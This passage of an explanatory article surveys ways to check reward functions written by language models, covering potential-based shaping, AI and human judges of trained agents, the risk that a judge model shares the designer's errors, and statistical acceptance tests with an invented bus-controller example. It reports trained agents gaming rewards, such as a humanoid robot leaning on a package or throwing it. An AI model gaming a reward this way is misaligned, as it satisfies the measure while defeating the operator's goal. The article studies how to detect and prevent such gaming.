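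Tuning was slow even with the coefficient, taking about 44 adjustments per person. An optimiser that maximised a smooth version of the coefficient found weights that led to 70% success without manual tuning, compared with 100% for the environment's standard reward function.

The coefficient is also unreliable when it is based on few comparisons. In the Gran Turismo system, Ma and colleagues used it to discard half of each round's ten reward functions before training. They later found that it predicted which reward functions would do better only after about 100 comparisons. Their searches collected at most 40, so the filter probably helped little.

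A reward function that ranks behaviour perfectly can still train a bad agent. The sparse bus reward encoded the operator's goal directly, so it would rank controllers much as the operator does, yet it trained the worst controller in the comparison. A ranking check can rule out a reward function that favours the wrong behaviour, but it doesn't show whether an agent will learn from one that favours the right behaviour.

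### Bonuses that can't change the best policy

Instead of testing each new bonus, a system can allow only *potential-based shaping*, the form of bonus that Ng, Harada and Russell proved harmless to the best policy:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, s′ the next state and Φ the potential. The theorem holds because, over an endless run, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except the first term:

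(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

The bonuses therefore add up to an amount that depends only on where the run began, which the agent can't change.

In the bonus for holding a key, Φ is 1 when the agent has the key and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, the agent earns 0.99 for picking up the key and loses 0.01 on every later step with it. If it keeps the key forever, it slowly loses the whole 0.99, so it gains nothing by refusing to open the door.

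The guarantee holds only if Φ depends only on the state and the bonus uses the same discount factor as the training. If a run stops after T steps, the sum has a leftover term, γᵀ times the potential of the final state, so designers normally set Φ to zero wherever a run can end. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that shaping preserves the ranking of all behaviours exactly when the runs being compared have the same distribution of starting states. Anyone who computes the alignment coefficient on shaped rewards should therefore compare only runs that meet this condition.

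A reward-design system could let the language model write only the potential Φ and have fixed code compute the bonus. This would rule out reward flooding with almost no extra work. But any error in the original reward would remain, and no choice of Φ can train the agent to account for something that reward leaves out, such as contact force. A badly chosen Φ can also slow learning so much that the agent never finds the best policy, so the trained agent still needs testing.

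The restriction would also exclude some good reward functions. The experts' dense bus reward dropped travel time and rewarded even gaps between buses, so it is not a shaped version of the travel-time reward, but it trained a far better controller.

### Judges that watch the agent

When nobody can write a good metric, a person or a model that interprets images can judge the trained agents. The Gran Turismo system of November 2025 uses both. In each of four rounds, it trains five agents, and GPT-4.1 compares every pair using video and driving data. The system ranks the agents from these ten comparisons. A person then watches the top agent and writes comments for GPT-4o, which designs the next reward functions.

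To evaluate the finished agents, Ma and colleagues set limits on the time a car spent touching other cars and the time it spent off the track. They took each limit from the worst of five agents trained with the reward function of GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent developed by experts. Any agent that broke a limit counted as finishing last.

| Version of the system | Agents within both limits | Agents that beat GT Sophy |
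|---|---|---|
| Five agents per round, AI judge, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One agent per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five agents per round, AI judge, AI comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Replacing the human comments with AI comments cut the number of acceptable agents from ten to three, a drop that would very rarely happen by chance. The difference between ten and eight could easily be chance. The human comments therefore seem to have kept the driving acceptable, but the AI judge's contribution is much less clear.

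The judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with human experts on 74% of pairs, close to the 79% on which the experts agreed with one another. With video alone, its agreement fell to 63%, so it relied heavily on the driving data. But comparing agents in pairs shows only which of the five is best, and all five may drive unacceptably. The limits on contact and off-track time would have caught this during the search, but the system applied them only at the end.

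The search also takes a lot of computation. GT Sophy's full training takes about ten days on one GPU and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Each trial run was a fifth as long, so the 20 runs in one search add up to about 40 days of machine time.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, June 2026) removes the person from the loop and uses more detailed verdicts. GPT-5 divides an instruction into subtasks, looks at images from each run, scores every subtask as failed, partly done or done, and explains why. These explanations guide the next revision.

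In one task, a humanoid robot must push a package to a target with both hands. Early in the search, the robot already succeeded every time, but by leaning on the package with its torso. An acceptance test on the success rate could not have distinguished this from pushing with both hands. GPT-5 detected the leaning and rewrote the reward function so that it rewarded forward movement only when both hands touched the package. Ratings of how well the robot followed the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Eureka's agent, which threw the package, scored 0.28.

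Across four humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent had an average rating of 0.70 and Eureka had 0.47, though the Reward Design Agent's success rates were slightly lower. On 12 shorter robot-arm tasks, the difference was small (0.95 and 0.87). Each humanoid search took 240 to 360 GPU hours, and Eureka had the same computing budget.

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, in which the language model creates the metric itself. From a description of the task, the model writes three small programs, each of which measures the agents in its own way and selects one. The reward function whose agent is selected most often goes forward to the next round.

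Cardenoso and Caarls ran ten searches on each of five control tasks. The best of the ten was comparable to or better than Eureka's best, although Eureka used metrics written by people. But for both systems, the average search did worse than the reward function supplied with the benchmark. Picking the best of ten also required the human-written metrics, so someone without them would not know which search to trust.

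Supplying LEARN-Opt with those metrics during the search made it more reliable. On a task where a four-legged robot must run fast, the average speed over ten searches rose from 6.3 to 8.1, and the standard deviation fell from 2.4 to 0.4. Asking each program to use more invented metrics made its choices agree less with the human metric, so extra scores help only if they measure the right things.

### Whether designer and judge share errors

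A judge adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the designer model. Suppose three judges are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time. If they always err together, the vote is no better than one judge. In the main LEARN-Opt experiments, the same small model wrote the reward functions and all three voting programs from the same task description. A misleading description could therefore cause the same error in all of them.

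The Reward Design Agent links designer and judge more directly. GPT-5 does both jobs, and its instructions as judge include the reward function's code, the value of each component during the run, and a request to cite those values as evidence. If the component for hand contact measured contact wrongly, the judge would treat the wrong number as evidence for its verdict.

Lee and colleagues used an older model, GPT-4.1, for the final ratings to reduce this bias. They gave it only the instruction and the video, which makes the result more convincing. But both models come from OpenAI and may miss the same things. Visual judgement was also least reliable on high-scoring clips in the BIRD comparison.

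None of these studies measured how often the designer and the judge make the same mistake. Hiding the reward code from the judge, using a judge model from another developer, and having people check a sample of the accepted agents can reduce the risk. The Gran Turismo results suggest that having a person review even one agent per round helps considerably.

### Separate limits with statistical guarantees

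When a judge or metric combines everything into one score, a gain in one respect can offset a loss in another. Separate limits prevent this. The main metric may improve or fall within a small tolerance, but each safety quantity must stay within a limit based on a fixed baseline, so that it doesn't drift across iterations.

A limit needs some allowance for noise. An equally safe agent trained under the same conditions as the five GT Sophy agents has a one-in-six chance of doing worse than all five on a given measure, and so of failing that limit by bad luck.

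*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turned this kind of test into an algorithm with a guarantee. The user chooses a minimum performance and a small probability δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below the minimum with probability at most δ. It was designed for cases where trying a bad policy could be costly or dangerous, so it works from records of earlier policies. A method from the same researchers' *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015) uses those records to compute a lower confidence bound on the new policy's performance.

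In a simulator, designers can run the new policy and compute the bound from its scores. The guarantee then covers only the simulator and the policy that passed the test, so an agent newly trained on the same reward function would need its own test.

The guarantee weakens as tests are repeated. The 2015 paper put the chance of an error over k tests at no more than 2δ, but *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. At δ = 5%, ten tests can carry a total risk of up to 50%. Keeping the total at 5% requires δ = 0.5% for each test, which is another reason to cap retries.

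*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) describes a similar rule for self-driving cars. The system adopts a new policy only if the lower bound on that policy's performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. But like the bus system's test, the rule treats the result it compares against as exact.

Allowing for uncertainty in both policies' performance can make the test too strict. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) points out that under one standard test, the baseline policy can fail a comparison with itself when uncertainty is large. The remedy is to compare the two policies under each possible version of the environment, so that effects common to both cancel out. Testing both bus controllers on the same random seeds has much the same effect.

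How much data a test needs depends on its assumptions. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls an algorithm *safe* if its guarantee holds without assuming a particular distribution of scores, and *semi-safe* if it relies on an approximation such as a t-test. One distribution-free bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) uses in its proofs. For a quantity between 0 and 1, n test runs and k candidates, the margin of error is:

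√( ln(k/δ) / 2n )

Suppose a transport operator wants to know the share of unfinished trips to within 5 percentage points, with δ = 5%. Testing one candidate takes about 600 simulated mornings, and testing ten takes about 1,060 each. Halving the margin would quadruple these numbers. If the share varies between mornings with a standard deviation of 2 points, a t-based bound gets within 1 point after 20 mornings. Running 20 mornings takes less than a third as much simulation as training one bus agent, while running 600 takes more than eight times as much as the training.

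*Seldonian algorithms*, which Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues introduced in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), extend the idea to several limits. The user writes a function gᵢ for each kind of unwanted behaviour, with a positive value meaning that the behaviour is unacceptable. The algorithm must ensure, for every i:

Pr( gᵢ(result) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δᵢ

For a limit of 2% on unfinished trips, g would be the share of unfinished trips minus 2%. If no candidate passes, a Seldonian algorithm reports that it found no solution.

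The name "Seldonian" comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. In one application, described in a UMass overview, the researchers predicted the grades of 43,303 students and checked whether the errors differed between men and women. Another application adjusted insulin doses for people with diabetes, but the group was not ready to try it on real patients, according to the Stanford News article *Stanford, UMass Amherst develop algorithms that train AI to avoid specific misbehaviors*.

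Adding limits doesn't make a bad candidate more likely to be accepted. A candidate that breaks a limit must still pass the test for that limit, and the chance of this is at most δ no matter how many other tests there are. But each added test is another chance to wrongly reject a good candidate. If five independent tests each wrongly reject a good candidate 5% of the time, it fails at least one of them 23% of the time.

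### A stricter test for the buses

A stricter version of the bus system's 10% test could use the feedback rule as its fixed baseline:

```
accept the new controller only if:
  travel time       ≤ last accepted + 15 s, and ≤ baseline
  unfinished trips  ≤ baseline + 0.5 percentage points
  longest wait      ≤ 1.10 × baseline
  holding time      ≤ 1.25 × baseline
  travel time on held-out demand ≤ baseline on that demand
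```

Each comparison uses the upper end of a confidence interval for the new controller. To measure travel time, the simulation runs until everyone has arrived. Unfinished trips are those still under way after four hours. The longest wait is the worst in each simulated morning, averaged over the test mornings. Held-out demand means passenger numbers not used in the search, such as those from a holiday or a day with a football match.

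The scores below are invented. Suppose the last accepted controller has an average travel time of 1,450 seconds. The baseline has a travel time of 1,470 seconds (1,530 on held-out demand), 1.5% unfinished trips, a longest wait of 900 seconds and an average hold of 12 seconds. The first row gives the resulting limits, and the other rows give the upper confidence bounds for seven candidates.

| Candidate (invented scores) | Travel time (s) | Unfinished trips | Longest wait (s) | Holding time (s) | Held-out travel time (s) | Result |
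|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Limit* | *1,465* | *2.0%* | *990* | *15* | *1,530* | |
| Steady improvement | 1,440 | 1.3% | 870 | 8 | 1,505 | Accept |
| Slight loss | 1,460 | 1.4% | 880 | 9 | 1,515 | Accept |
| Never holds a bus | 1,490 | 12.0% | 1,900 | 0 | 1,590 | Reject on all but holding |
| Strands some passengers | 1,445 | 4.0% | 960 | 9 | 1,520 | Reject on unfinished trips |
| Leaves uneven gaps | 1,425 | 1.6% | 1,500 | 6 | 1,500 | Reject on longest wait |
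| Holds buses too long | 1,462 | 1.8% | 800 | 28 | 1,525 | Reject on holding time |
| Suits only the usual demand | 1,420 | 1.1% | 850 | 7 | 1,610 | Reject on held-out demand |

The original test would accept all seven, because its limit is 1,595 seconds. A system that picked the shortest travel time would choose the last candidate, which does worst on unfamiliar demand. The new test still allows the slight loss, so the search can continue through a temporary setback, but further losses can't take travel time above the baseline's 1,470 seconds.

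With 30 test mornings on the usual demand and 30 on held-out demand, the test takes slightly less simulation than training one agent. Measuring the longest wait may take more mornings, since it depends on a single passenger each morning. The designer model shouldn't see the held-out scores.

Someone still has to decide what to measure. This version of the test has no limit on crowding or missed connections, so a controller could make both worse and still pass. The test might also reject Yu and colleagues' best controller for the Beijing lines, which left gaps that were less even than those under the feedback rule. They don't report the longest waits, so we can't tell whether it would pass.
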